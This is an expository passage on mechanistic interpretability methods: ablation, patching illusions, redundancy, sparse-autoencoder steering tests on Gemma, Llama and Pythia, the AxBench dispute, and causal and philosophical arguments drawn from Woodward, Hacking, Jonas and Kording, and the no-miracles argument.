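Some sentiment remains, mixed with formality. If sentiment (s) and formality (f) are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, 0.6s + f can be 1.6, 0.4, −0.4 or −1.6. A second probe that outputs "favourable" only for 1.6 is right 75% of the time. Deleting what the second probe uses removes the rest of the sentiment, but it also removes all the formality, because the space had only two dimensions.

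A real layer has far more dimensions, but repeated deletion can still remove other information. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared the drop in performance with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions. If the first drop were no larger than the second, it would be little evidence that the model uses part of speech. The method also removes only what a linear probe can detect, so a model that still performs well may be using the property in a form the probes missed.

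### A patch that works through an unused route

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can succeed along a direction that plays no part in the model's normal computation. Consider a layer with three neurons and a concept c that is either +1 or −1:

- h₁ = c, but no later layer reads this neuron.
- h₂ = 0 on every natural input, though later layers would respond to it.
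- h₃ = c, which is the route the network really uses.

The output is h₃ + 3h₂, so in normal use it always equals c.

Now a researcher proposes that the concept lies along the diagonal (1, 1) in the plane of h₁ and h₂. The activation along this direction is proportional to c, so the examples fit and a probe would be perfect. The researcher then patches the direction from an input with c = +1 into one with c = −1. The first two neurons differ between these inputs by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). The patch therefore gives

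$$(h_1, h_2) = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1),$$

and the output moves from −1 to −1 + 3 × 1 = +2.

The patch took information from a neuron that the network ignores and wrote it into one that is normally silent. The neuron that actually carries the concept, h₃, stayed at −1 throughout, so the patch only seems to confirm that the diagonal carries it. An output of +2 might make the researcher suspicious, since the network never produces it naturally. But if the network had computed its output as h₃ + 2h₂, the patch would have produced exactly +1 and looked perfect.

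Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that testing the two components separately reveals the problem. Patching h₁ alone changes nothing because no later layer uses it, and patching h₂ alone changes nothing because it is zero in both inputs. Patching h₃ alone moves the output from −1 to +1. The risk is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction has the largest effect, since in this example the diagonal has a larger effect than h₃, the real route.

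In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered intuitive and desirable explanations. A test based on it could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches.

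The reply is a reason not to dismiss a direction just because part of it is unread. But in the three-neuron example, the patch works and the researcher's explanation is still wrong. The two sides mainly disagree about how often this happens in real models, and the answer may depend on where researchers patch the model. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, note that the original construction concerns the neurons inside one kind of layer. Makelov and colleagues argued that the problem was less likely in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads and adds to.

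### Redundancy and compensation

Ablation can fail in the opposite way, by missing a feature that the network does use. Suppose two neurons a and b are both 1 for favourable reviews and 0 for the rest, and the output is max(a, b). On a favourable review, setting either neuron to zero leaves the output at 1 because the other neuron is still 1. Someone who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters, although setting both to zero changes the output to 0.

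Copying the value of a from a favourable review into an unfavourable one gives max(1, 0) = 1, so this test succeeds completely. If the output were min(a, b), the results would be reversed. Removing either neuron alone would change the verdict on a favourable review, but copying only one neuron's value into an unfavourable review would not. A feature can therefore pass a test of sufficiency and fail a test of necessity, or the reverse, purely because of how the network combines it with other features.

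A network may also compensate for an ablation. A later component sometimes changes what it does only after the ablation, unlike a redundant neuron, which is active all along. Che and Li cite two studies, one by McGrath and colleagues and one by Rushing and Nanda, in which later parts of a model made up for edits to its attention layers or heads. The measured effect of such an ablation is the effect of losing the component minus whatever the rest of the network compensates for.

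Split latents in a sparse autoencoder, such as the two for "mathematics", cause the same problem. With absorption, however, ablating the latent for "short" would also remove the information that the word starts with S. Researchers can ablate groups of latents to catch redundancy, but the number of groups grows quickly, and 20 candidates already make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

Another test is downstream rescue. The researcher edits the network at an early point, disturbing both the feature and the behaviour, then restores only the feature at a later layer. If the behaviour returns, the early edit disturbed it through that feature. Rescue can detect one of two interchangeable carriers, since restoring *a* in the max example brings the output back to 1.

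### Does a model use the features that steer it?

Che and Li used these tests on features other researchers had published. Their main case was a pair of latents in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Ferrando and colleagues had found that one latent responds to the names of people, films, cities and songs that the model has learned facts about, and the other to names it hasn't. Steering with the second latent made the model decline to answer questions.

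Further tests supported the original evidence. On 800 new names, the two latents separated known from unknown names with AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745. On 400 questions about unknown names, steering with the unknown-entity latent raised the share that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

Che and Li then tested whether the latent has this effect at values it takes without intervention. On 400 new questions, they set it to around the 95th percentile of its natural values at the last token of the name. The share of declined questions rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When they instead set it at the same token to the value that the published steering reaches, which is higher than any they had seen in an unedited run, the share rose by 12 points. The published steering also edits every token from the name to the end of the prompt, which may explain why its effect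 was larger still.

The known-entity latent failed a similar test. Over 500 pairs of questions, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the entire activation from the common name into the question with the rare one recovered 10.6 points, so the relevant information was at that place in the network. Copying only the latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

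To compare features, Che and Li paired inputs that differed in the concept, such as a question about an unknown film and a question about a known one. Installation copies the feature's value from the input that shows the behaviour into the one that doesn't, and removal does the opposite. Each score is a fraction of the natural difference in behaviour. For installation,

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\text{behaviour after installation} - \text{behaviour before}}{\text{natural difference between the inputs}}.$$

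A score of 1 means the feature's natural value reproduces the whole difference. Besides the two latents, they tested directions made by subtracting the average activation for known names from the average for unknown ones. They also tested a set of 147 latents that Marks and colleagues had linked to subject–verb agreement in a much smaller model, Pythia-70M.

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
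|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement latents, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

The agreement latents are the strongest case in the table. When Che and Li copied the latents' values from "The nurse" to "The nurses", the model's preference between "is" and "are" almost completely switched, and the results of all three tests agreed. This supports a claim about the 147 latents as a set, but doesn't show what any one of them contributes.

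The two Gemma latents did poorly on both installation and removal, and the results were so uncertain that the true effects could have been zero. The unknown-entity latent can therefore steer the model strongly while explaining little of why it ordinarily declines to answer. Che and Li suggest that a very large edit to the latent affects later computations that its natural variation never does. If so, the edit's effect would resemble that of the silent neuron in the patching illusion.

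The Llama direction only partly resembles one of two redundant carriers. Installing it had a large effect and removing it had almost none, as redundancy would predict, but restoring it should also have brought back most of the behaviour, and rescue reached only 0.26. Che and Li mention compensation as a possible reason for the low removal and rescue scores. The Gemma direction fits the min example better, because removing it does considerable damage but installing or restoring it alone achieves little. These explanations are guesses about the rest of the network, which the tests did not examine.

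If removing a feature at one place in a network has little effect, that is only weak evidence against the feature. Che and Li also tested a previously studied direction for refusing harmful requests. Setting it to zero at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it from every layer and token lowered them by 45.

The scores also depended on how a value was written into the network. For the agreement latents, Che and Li first added the decoder's directions, which gave the results in the table. They then searched for an edit that would make the SAE's encoder output almost exactly the target values. This second edit matched those values more closely, but installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. The later layers take the activation itself as input, not the encoder's output, so an edit that matches better in the encoder is not necessarily more natural for the model.

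### Choosing latents by their activations

The mismatch between tracking and steering also affects which latents researchers choose. They usually rank latents by how closely their activations follow a behaviour, then ablate or steer the top ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that this ranking can be a poor predictor of what those interventions will do.

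In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language commonly spoken in Turkey and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that ranked first for this kind of question hardly changed this probability. Ablating the latent that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit to the activation was only a quarter of the size. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

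A neuron can predict a network's output without affecting it. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation on natural examples, and the output is simply the second neuron's activation. The first neuron then predicts the output perfectly, and a probe that reads it would predict that raising it by one raises the output by one. Raising it actually has no effect on the output, but more natural examples would not reveal this because the two activations match in all of them.

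To predict an intervention, Guo and colleagues instead use the gradient of the output F with respect to the activation. If an intervention changes the activation by Δ(h), its effect is approximately

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\big],$$

averaged over the prompts. This needs one backward pass through the network for each prompt, and no intervention. They compared these predictions with a linear probe's on four pairs of a language model and an SAE, using up to eleven tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers.

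When Guo and colleagues steered by a small amount, the actual change closely matched the gradient's prediction, which was typically only 3–5% as large as the probe's. For ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe was right in only 17–35%. The probe's figure is below chance partly because they counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe often predicted no change because it read only the last token, and many latents were active only on earlier ones.

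The gradient became less reliable as the edits grew. When Guo and colleagues steered by as much as a latent's highest observed activation, the gradient still had the right sign for nearly every latent. At five times that amount, most effects differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size, so researchers have to test edits that large to learn what they do. Templeton and colleagues' bridge example used a value of that order.

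Guo and colleagues also used the gradient to select up to ten latents for each task. In every model and task, ablating these latents had a larger average effect on new prompts than ablating latents chosen by correlation. This is a good reason to use gradients when the goal is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the chosen latents are labeled correctly or that the model normally relies on them, and they leave that question open.

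### Steering as a check on labels

Researchers sometimes check a latent's automatic label by steering with the latent. Ronge and colleagues tried this with the open model Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs for all 32 of its layers, to test whether Anthropic's demonstrations of interpretable and steerable features would replicate on another model.

Initial evidence supported the label "mentions of coffee and related terms" for a latent in layer 18. The latent was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Steering with it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and steering in the opposite direction stopped the model from mentioning coffee in a sentence that called for it.

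Another latent, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee", but it was also active on "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but it wrote "casket" when they strongly suppressed the latent. Suppressing the concept of coffee should not have had this effect, so the steering, like the activations, suggests that the latent represents the letters "coff".

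Other results were harder to interpret. A latent for tennis changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. A latent for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5 but tea at strengths 6 and 8. A latent labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at every strength tested.

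Ronge and colleagues present these cases as examples, not as a representative sample, so the cases don't show what share of latents behave unexpectedly. They also used a fixed random seed, and a single continuation is a noisy measure of the effect of steering. Baseball may have been only slightly more likely than soccer, in which case almost any intervention could have changed which one the model produced. Measuring the probabilities of "tennis", "soccer" and "baseball" at each strength would show whether the tennis latent was already raising the probability of tennis at strength 1.

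They conclude that AI safety research should pay less attention to what a feature represents and more to whether its effects on the output are predictable. That is sensible for someone who only wants to control a model, but predictable steering is not enough to establish what the model is representing, as Che and Li's unknown-entity latent shows.

### The dispute over AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering on a much larger scale. They took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of SAE latents for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Each steering method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction, and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

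$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A single 0 makes the score 0, so a method gets no credit for turning every answer into a string of words about coffee.

For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning, which changes the model's weights. At both steering and detecting the concept in a text, SAEs did worse than the simple method of subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

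Jørgensen and Hansen dispute this in their May 2026 paper. They suspected that many automatic labels were wrong, which would make the latents look worse than they are. A latent that represents cricket but is labeled "baseball" will fail a test of baseball however well it steers. They therefore matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to tags that people gave their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. After discarding latents that seemed to have little influence on the output, they kept the 50 best matches among common tags for each site.

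They also chose the steering strength separately for each latent. They say AxBench used one strength for all latents, although Wu and colleagues' description of the method seems to allow a different one for each concept. On several of the sites, steering with the selected latents worked about as well as LoRA, a popular form of finetuning, did in AxBench. The selected latents still did worse than prompting.

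The comparison with LoRA is less favourable to SAEs than it looks, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, probably because tags like "baseball" are simpler than many automatic labels, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen partly answer this objection by measuring only whether the text included the concept. On that measure, the selected latents nearly matched prompting, whereas randomly chosen latents with their automatic labels had been far behind.

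The two papers are compatible on the main facts. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their automatic labels, the scores were about as low as those in AxBench. So a typical labelled latent steers poorly towards its label, but a carefully selected minority works well. Someone who reads a label in a public database should assume that the latent steers poorly unless there is evidence otherwise.

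Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another benchmark in which SAEs did badly. When the task was to control the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answered, the method using the difference between average activations scored 84.5 and the SAE version scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

Jørgensen and Hansen consider successful steering good evidence that a label is true, because it can't be an accident of one collection of text. Steering does rule out some accidents, since latents that only correlated with baseball posts would not have made the model write about baseball. But Jørgensen and Hansen used the steering strengths that produced the best text, whether or not the latents reach those values naturally. Their results are evidence that steering with these latents can make the model write about baseball, but they don't show whether the model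 uses the latents when it reads or writes about baseball without steering.

### Tests of specificity

An intervention can have the predicted effect along with many others. Steering along the sentiment direction might make reviews more favourable, but also less formal, shorter and full of exclamation marks. Specificity tests measure these other effects.

The most informative interventions test a label against its rivals. Ronge and colleagues studied a latent labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It was also active when a text discussed the exposure of a photograph, which suggested that it simply represented the word "exposure". When they suppressed it in a sentence about camera settings, the model wrote about the "way a picture looks" instead of its exposure. This change would be expected if the latent represented the word, but the official label gave no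 reason to expect it.

A researcher could test the label "positive sentiment" against the rival label "the reviewer recommends this film" by steering the model along the sentiment direction as it reads a review. The researcher would then ask the model whether the writer enjoyed the film and whether the writer thinks others should see it. If steering changes the first answer but not the second, the result favors "positive sentiment". If both answers change, the direction may carry both concepts, or the model may infer the recommendation from the sentiment. Reviews in which sentiment and recommendation differ, such as one by a bored critic who urges parents to take their children, would help distinguish these explanations.

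To test whether the choice of direction matters, a researcher can add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector and measure the same behaviour. In a 4,000-dimensional space, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with the sentiment direction, so it adds almost no sentiment. If the random vector changes nearly as many verdicts as the steering vector does, the model was reacting to the size of the disturbance. This would also be a useful control for the change from baseball to soccer.

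Comparing a latent's direction only with random directions is a weak test, though, because a network may be fairly insensitive to most random directions and much more sensitive to any direction it uses for something. Comparing it with other latents' directions, scaled to the same length, is a stricter test. If steering with a latent for legal language makes reviews just as favourable as steering with the latent labelled "positive sentiment", the effect gives little support to that label.

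Researchers also check whether steering harms the model's unrelated abilities. Ronge and colleagues report that Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered with 29 features and found that strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's score on a broad test of knowledge. Ronge and colleagues object that a feature with no effect on anything would also pass this check. The score on unrelated tasks is therefore informative only alongside the effect on the intended behaviour at the same strength. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention a study by O'Brien and colleagues in which strengthening refusal impaired unrelated abilities, so steering can produce the intended behaviour and still be far from specific to it.

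Damage to other tasks does not cancel the intended effect, but it weakens the evidence for the label. Sometimes the label is too narrow. If ablating the sentiment direction also makes the model worse at judging whether a contract term is good for the buyer, the direction may represent something broader, such as "good for someone", which would include praise for films. A researcher could test that label on contracts, medical results and football scores. If the ablation also harms arithmetic and spelling, a broader label is unlikely to explain the results, and the edit has probably just damaged the model.

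## How intervening differs from perceiving

Perceiving here means learning about a thing from its effects on the observer, without changing it. A birdwatcher with binoculars does this, and so does a researcher who reads the passages that activate a feature or trains a probe on recorded activations. In ablation, steering and patching, by contrast, the researcher changes the thing under study. The difference matters most when an observed pattern has a cause that the observer hasn't thought of.

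### A correlation that vanishes under intervention

Suppose that half of the prompts a language model receives are about medicine. The model recommends seeing a doctor in 90% of its answers to these prompts and in 10% of its answers to the others. Feature A, in a middle layer, is on for every medical prompt and off for every other prompt, but no later layer reads it. A researcher who only watches the feature and the answers will find that

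$$P(\text{advice} \mid A\text{ on}) - P(\text{advice} \mid A\text{ off}) = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8.$$

With a gap of 80 percentage points, it would be natural to conclude that A produces the advice. Now the researcher sets A by hand, whatever the prompt is about. Half of the prompts are still medical, so

$$P(\text{advice} \mid do(A\text{ on})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5,$$

where "do" marks a value that someone has set and not merely observed. The calculation for switching A off is identical and also gives 0.5, so the gap is zero. The topic of the prompt, Z, switched A on and separately made the advice likely. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder.

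In a different network, the topic might switch on A, and A might then produce the advice. An observer would see the same 80-point gap. Observing a million more prompts would make the estimate of the gap more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two networks. Setting A directly would distinguish them, because the rate of advice in the second network would be 90% with A on and 10% with A off.

Observation can sometimes deal with a confounder. If A misfired on a random 5% of prompts, the gap would be 72 points, but among medical prompts alone the model would give the advice equally often with A on and with A off. To discover this, the researcher would have to think of sorting the prompts by topic, whereas setting A works even if no one has thought of Z. In the original example, sorting would not help, because A is on for every medical prompt.

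Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem for refusals. Activations in one layer may predict whether a model will refuse a request because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. They use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that separates three kinds of question: whether A goes with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case. Evidence about one kind of question does not in general answer the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method had established. That figure depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use only out of habit.

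### When has someone set a feature?

The calculation took it for granted that the researcher could set A and nothing else. In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, the philosopher James Woodward spelled out what this requires. To test whether A affects an output, an intervention has to

- change A;
- override A's usual causes, so that A's value depends only on the intervention;
- affect the output, if at all, only through A;
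- be statistically independent of anything else that affects the output by another route.

A drug trial shows why the last two conditions matter. If taking a pill makes patients hopeful and hope helps them recover, some of the pill's effect doesn't come from the drug. If doctors give the pill mainly to healthier patients, the treated group will do better even if the drug is useless.

Researchers can easily change a feature in a neural network, and replacing its value completely overrides its usual causes. Steering overrides them only partly, because it adds a fixed amount to a value that still depends on the text. Researchers can also easily keep the edit independent of the prompt by running every prompt both with and without the edit. It would not be independent if they steered only on harmful prompts and compared the results with those from unsteered harmless ones.

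The requirement that an edit affect the output only through A causes most of the problems, and whether an edit meets it depends on what A stands for. If A is just the number along a direction, an edit that changes only that number meets the requirement automatically. But researchers usually want to know about a concept. In the earlier example, steering along the sentiment probe's direction met the requirement for the number but not for sentiment, because it also lowered formality, which could itself affect the output.

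The result of an edit can't test a causal claim if we also use that result to decide whether the edit was clean. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, X and Y, and Sofia tells him that X causes Y. She predicts that if he sets Y to 5, X will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes Y equal 5, but X is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on X too. He tries other things until Y is 5 and X looks normal, and Sofia then says her prediction was correct.

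Sofia would have rejected any result that contradicted her prediction that setting Y leaves X unchanged. If an experiment counts as setting Y only when X stays the same, her prediction holds even if Y causes X. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under such a rule, every causal model that fits the observations also passes every experiment.

Interpretability researchers could easily make Sofia's mistake. Suppose that steering along the "positive sentiment" direction makes a model's verdicts on films less favourable. A defender of the label can say that the edit must have disturbed some other feature, and may be right. But if the defender accepts only the edits that raise the verdicts, no result can count against the label. Researchers can avoid this by deciding beforehand which edits count, using measurements other than the predicted effect. They might check whether the edited value lies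 in its natural range and whether probes for other concepts give the same readings as before. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that in ordinary science, laboratory protocols and background knowledge often settle which interventions count, without anyone stating the criteria.

### Hacking's microscopes

Microscopists also study things that they can't inspect without instruments. In 1981, the philosopher Ian Hacking asked whether we see through a microscope at all (Franklin 1993, *Experimental Questions*). Bas van Fraassen had argued in *The Scientific Image* that we don't. He pointed out that a traveller could in principle go to Jupiter and look at the moons seen through a telescope, but nobody can shrink to the size of a paramecium and look at it directly. On his view, a good scientific theory has to be right about what people can observe, and they can accept it without believing the rest.

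Hacking, in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, replied that biologists use the microscope to do things, while van Fraassen had treated it as something to look through. They dissect a fruit fly under it, or push a tiny glass needle through a cell wall, turn a screw, and watch fluid come out in the part of the cell they were aiming at. With practice, they learn to tell real structures from artifacts of the instrument or the preparation, even if they know little optics. Microscopists have not always had this skill. As late as the 1860s, they were still debating whether certain globules, which turned out to be artifacts, were part of living matter.

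Hacking also argued that when microscopes relying on quite different physical processes show the same structure, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the structure were an artifact of any one of them. Biologists view some tiny manufactured grids this way, and in those cases there is no doubt about what is there. Physicists also use electrons as tools, building equipment that uses their known effects to investigate something else. Hacking thought this gave a better reason to believe in electrons than the success of any theory about them.

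These arguments apply only partly to features. Acting on a cell part is good evidence that the part exists, but a direction in activation space needs no such evidence, since any list of coefficients defines one. Researchers want to know whether that direction functions as a unit in the network's computation. An effect from a large enough edit doesn't show this, because a large enough edit along an arbitrary direction will often have an effect too. Hacking's point about skill does apply to features. He jokes that a beginner at the eyepiece may end up drawing his own reflected eye, and someone who labels a list of passages without testing the label runs much the same risk.

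The argument from agreement depends on how different the instruments are. A probe, a difference between average activations and a sparse autoencoder may all pick out nearly the same direction, but they read the same activations, usually detect only linear structure, and are often applied to the same texts. When a sparse autoencoder latent and an ordinary probe both picked up on punctuation in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, they agreed because of a quirk in the dataset. The study of curve detectors in InceptionV1 came closer to Hacking's standard, because synthetic images, rotated photographs and the network's weights could each have contradicted the label in a different way.

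Using a feature as a tool is the most demanding of these tests, but it gives the least evidence about whether the feature's label is correct. *Five Theses on Instrumental Realism* (1988) applied the idea to computers. It argues that a phrase like "computer beliefs" can refer to something, even though we can't point at a belief, because we can manipulate these things, whatever they may be, and get reliable and reproducible effects. It adds that a word can refer to a real thing even when its users misunderstand that thing. If that is right, a latent labelled "positive sentiment" might be a real and useful part of a model even if the label is wrong.

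### What a network allows that a brain does not

Neuroscientists also study large networks of simple units and argue about what the units represent, but they have much less control over those networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that interpretability researchers know every weight, make exact observations, can repeat an experiment perfectly, and can intervene anywhere. For comparison, they imagine a physicist who could measure and move each atom at will. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how far neuroscience was from such access and control at the time.

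| What a network allows | The position with brains | What a researcher gains |
|---|---|---|
| Complete recording of every activation | Even the best studies capture limited detail, often in simple organisms. | Any confounder inside the network is somewhere in the record, though perhaps in a form nobody recognises. |
| Exact replay of an input | Neurons behave partly at random, and other regions can take over from damaged ones. | If two runs differ only in one edit, the edit caused any difference in the output. |
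| Any value, set at any point | Removing single neurons was only becoming possible, and only in simple systems. | The researcher can test one number, or any combination of them. |
| Known weights | Maps of the connections contain errors and omit what each connection does. | The researcher can calculate the effect of a very small edit without making it. |

Exact replay is probably the most valuable of these. A doctor can't give a patient a drug, rewind time and then withhold it, so trials compare groups and estimate an average effect. With a network, a researcher can run the same prompt with the feature on and again with it off, as long as any random draws used to choose words are the same in both runs. In the medical example, this would show that switching A never changes an answer, which is a stronger result than two averages of 50%.

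Replay therefore comes close to answering Pearl's question about what would have happened in one particular case. Joshi and colleagues allow that a successful edit can show what would have caused a refusal in a given run, but warn that this doesn't extend to other prompts. The answer also applies only to the exact edit the researcher made. To find out what the model would have answered had it not recognised the prompt as medical, a researcher still has to decide which activations would have been different.

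Knowing a network's weights makes the boundary between perceiving and intervening less sharp. Guo and colleagues used gradients from unaltered runs to predict the effects of small steering edits. A neuroscientist who watched a neuron fire would have no comparable gradients, because a recording of activity doesn't include the rules that turn it into behaviour.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would work on a system that people already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and built a simulation of it that tracks the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours. They had the complete wiring diagram and about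 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of simulated activity.

In one experiment, they removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

| Effect of removing the transistor | Transistors | Share of 3,510 |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| No game starts | 1,560 | 44% |
| One or two games fail to start | 385 | 11% |

Some transistors in the last row were necessary for just one of the games. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", as the logic of many brain-lesion studies might suggest. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and a game fails to start without one of them because it happens to need that operation. Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would hold for other games.

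The experiment met Woodward's conditions about as well as any experiment could, and the causal claim was true, since Donkey Kong did not start without that transistor. The mistake was to name the transistor after Donkey Kong when the researchers had tested only a few behaviours. A researcher who ablates a latent and checks film reviews, arithmetic and spelling can make the same mistake. If only the reviews suffer, "sentiment" will look like the right label, but after testing a fourth task the researcher might conclude that the latent does something quite different, such as handling adjectives.

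Jonas and Kording thought the removals would have been more informative if they could have isolated a single function, for example by making the processor repeat one mathematical operation. A researcher who already suspected that some transistors formed an adder could go further by setting the circuit's inputs to every combination of 0 and 1 and checking whether its outputs were always the correct sum and carry. Very few circuits other than an adder would pass this test. The study is therefore a better argument against removing parts without a hypothesis than against intervention in general.

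The processor is an imperfect stand-in for a language model because engineers designed it, and its parts have functions taught in a first engineering course. A trained network may have no such tidy description, which makes the warning more serious. Complete data and single-part removals did not recover the known answer in a system with 3,510 transistors of one physical type, so there is little reason to expect them to be enough in a system with billions of weights and no known answer.

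### What an intervention leaves open

Researchers still have to observe and describe the result of an intervention. Williams and colleagues criticise the habit of contrasting the study of mechanisms with the study of behaviour, since researchers usually learn what a component does by changing it and watching how the model behaves. Those observations can be misinterpreted or incomplete. If steering makes a model's reviews sound warmer, one reader may call the change "more positive" and another "more polite". Jonas and Kording recorded only whether each game started, so they would have missed the effect of a removal that ruined only the later levels.

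An intervention also gives more evidence about the carrier than about its content. If ablating the sentiment direction lowers a model's accuracy on film reviews, it does so whatever the researcher calls that direction. Williams and colleagues ask what makes it true that something represents cats and not cat-shaped things. An intervention helps to answer that only if the test includes cases where the two differ, such as a cat curled into a ball or a cat-shaped cushion. Joshi and colleagues therefore describe a successful steering direction as a control handle, and they want further evidence before saying that the model represents the concept.

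Finally, the researcher may have forced the network into a state that it never reaches by itself. Similarly, a textbook Hacking quotes tells microscopists to make sure that the details they see are not damage from preparing the specimen. The steering effect of Che and Li's unknown-entity latent and the patching illusion both relied on activations that researchers don't see in unedited runs. Such results matter if unusual inputs might push the network into the same state, but they are much weaker evidence of how it handles an ordinary review.

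A researcher needs to observe unedited runs before choosing a realistic edit, because only those runs show which values a feature takes and which other features occur with it.

### The no-miracles argument

Researchers can see a network's weights directly, but not its features. They propose features to explain what the network does, much as physicists once proposed electrons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend belief in features with an argument about science associated with Hilary Putnam. They argue that our best theories accurately predict things nobody had yet observed, which would be a miracle if the theories were badly wrong. The theories are therefore probably close to the truth, and the things they describe probably exist.

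Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument to both the network and a researcher's explanation of it. The network succeeds on examples that were not in its training data, which they say would be a miracle if nothing inside the network corresponded to anything in the world. Similarly, if an explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations behave as representations should when someone intervenes on them, the explanation is probably close to what the network computes.

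The argument about networks supports only the general conclusion that a network that predicts well must track something. That could be punctuation or a hundred small associations between phrases and verdicts, so we can't use the argument to single out one latent or one label.

The argument about explanations is more useful, but it depends heavily on what counts as success. In the medical example, the theory that A produces the advice would correctly predict 90% of the model's answers to new prompts. The theory is false, but its success is no miracle, because A and the advice have a common cause. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this case by requiring that a theory also succeed under intervention.

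Even then, the number of rival explanations matters. Suppose researchers consider 50 explanations, one of which is right. If the right one always passes a test and each wrong one has a 10% chance of passing, about five wrong ones will pass too. An explanation that passes then has only about a 17% chance of being right, even though any particular wrong explanation was unlikely to pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that earlier formal versions of the argument neglected this base rate, and they cite one that accounts for it. They also concede that the tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak to support the conclusion.

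A more basic objection is that incompatible explanations can succeed equally well. Joshi and colleagues note that many directions may predict sentiment with similar accuracy, and that several accounts of how a network works may fit the same inputs and outputs. If two incompatible explanations have passed every test so far, at least one of them is false despite passing. Formal results suggest that, for some kinds of evidence, such incompatible explanations are common.

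Someone who takes van Fraassen's side can use a dictionary of features for prediction and control without believing that the network contains those features. Joshi and colleagues prefer structuralism, which the mathematician Henri Poincaré held about physics. On this view, science gives us knowledge of the relations between things, and these relations can survive when our ideas about the things themselves change. For example, two dictionaries may divide praise into latents differently but agree that a certain layer carries information about praise and that the verdict depends on it. The success of both dictionaries is a good reason to believe what they agree on, but a poor reason to believe that either list of latents is the right one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further claim that each network has a single true explanation needs more support than this argument can give.

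### Iron filings

Joshi and colleagues illustrate their view with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but bringing a magnet close does. Likewise, what a researcher can find out about a network depends on which interactions with it are available. They call these interactions "affordances", a term from the psychologist James Gibson. They use "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available interactions can't distinguish.

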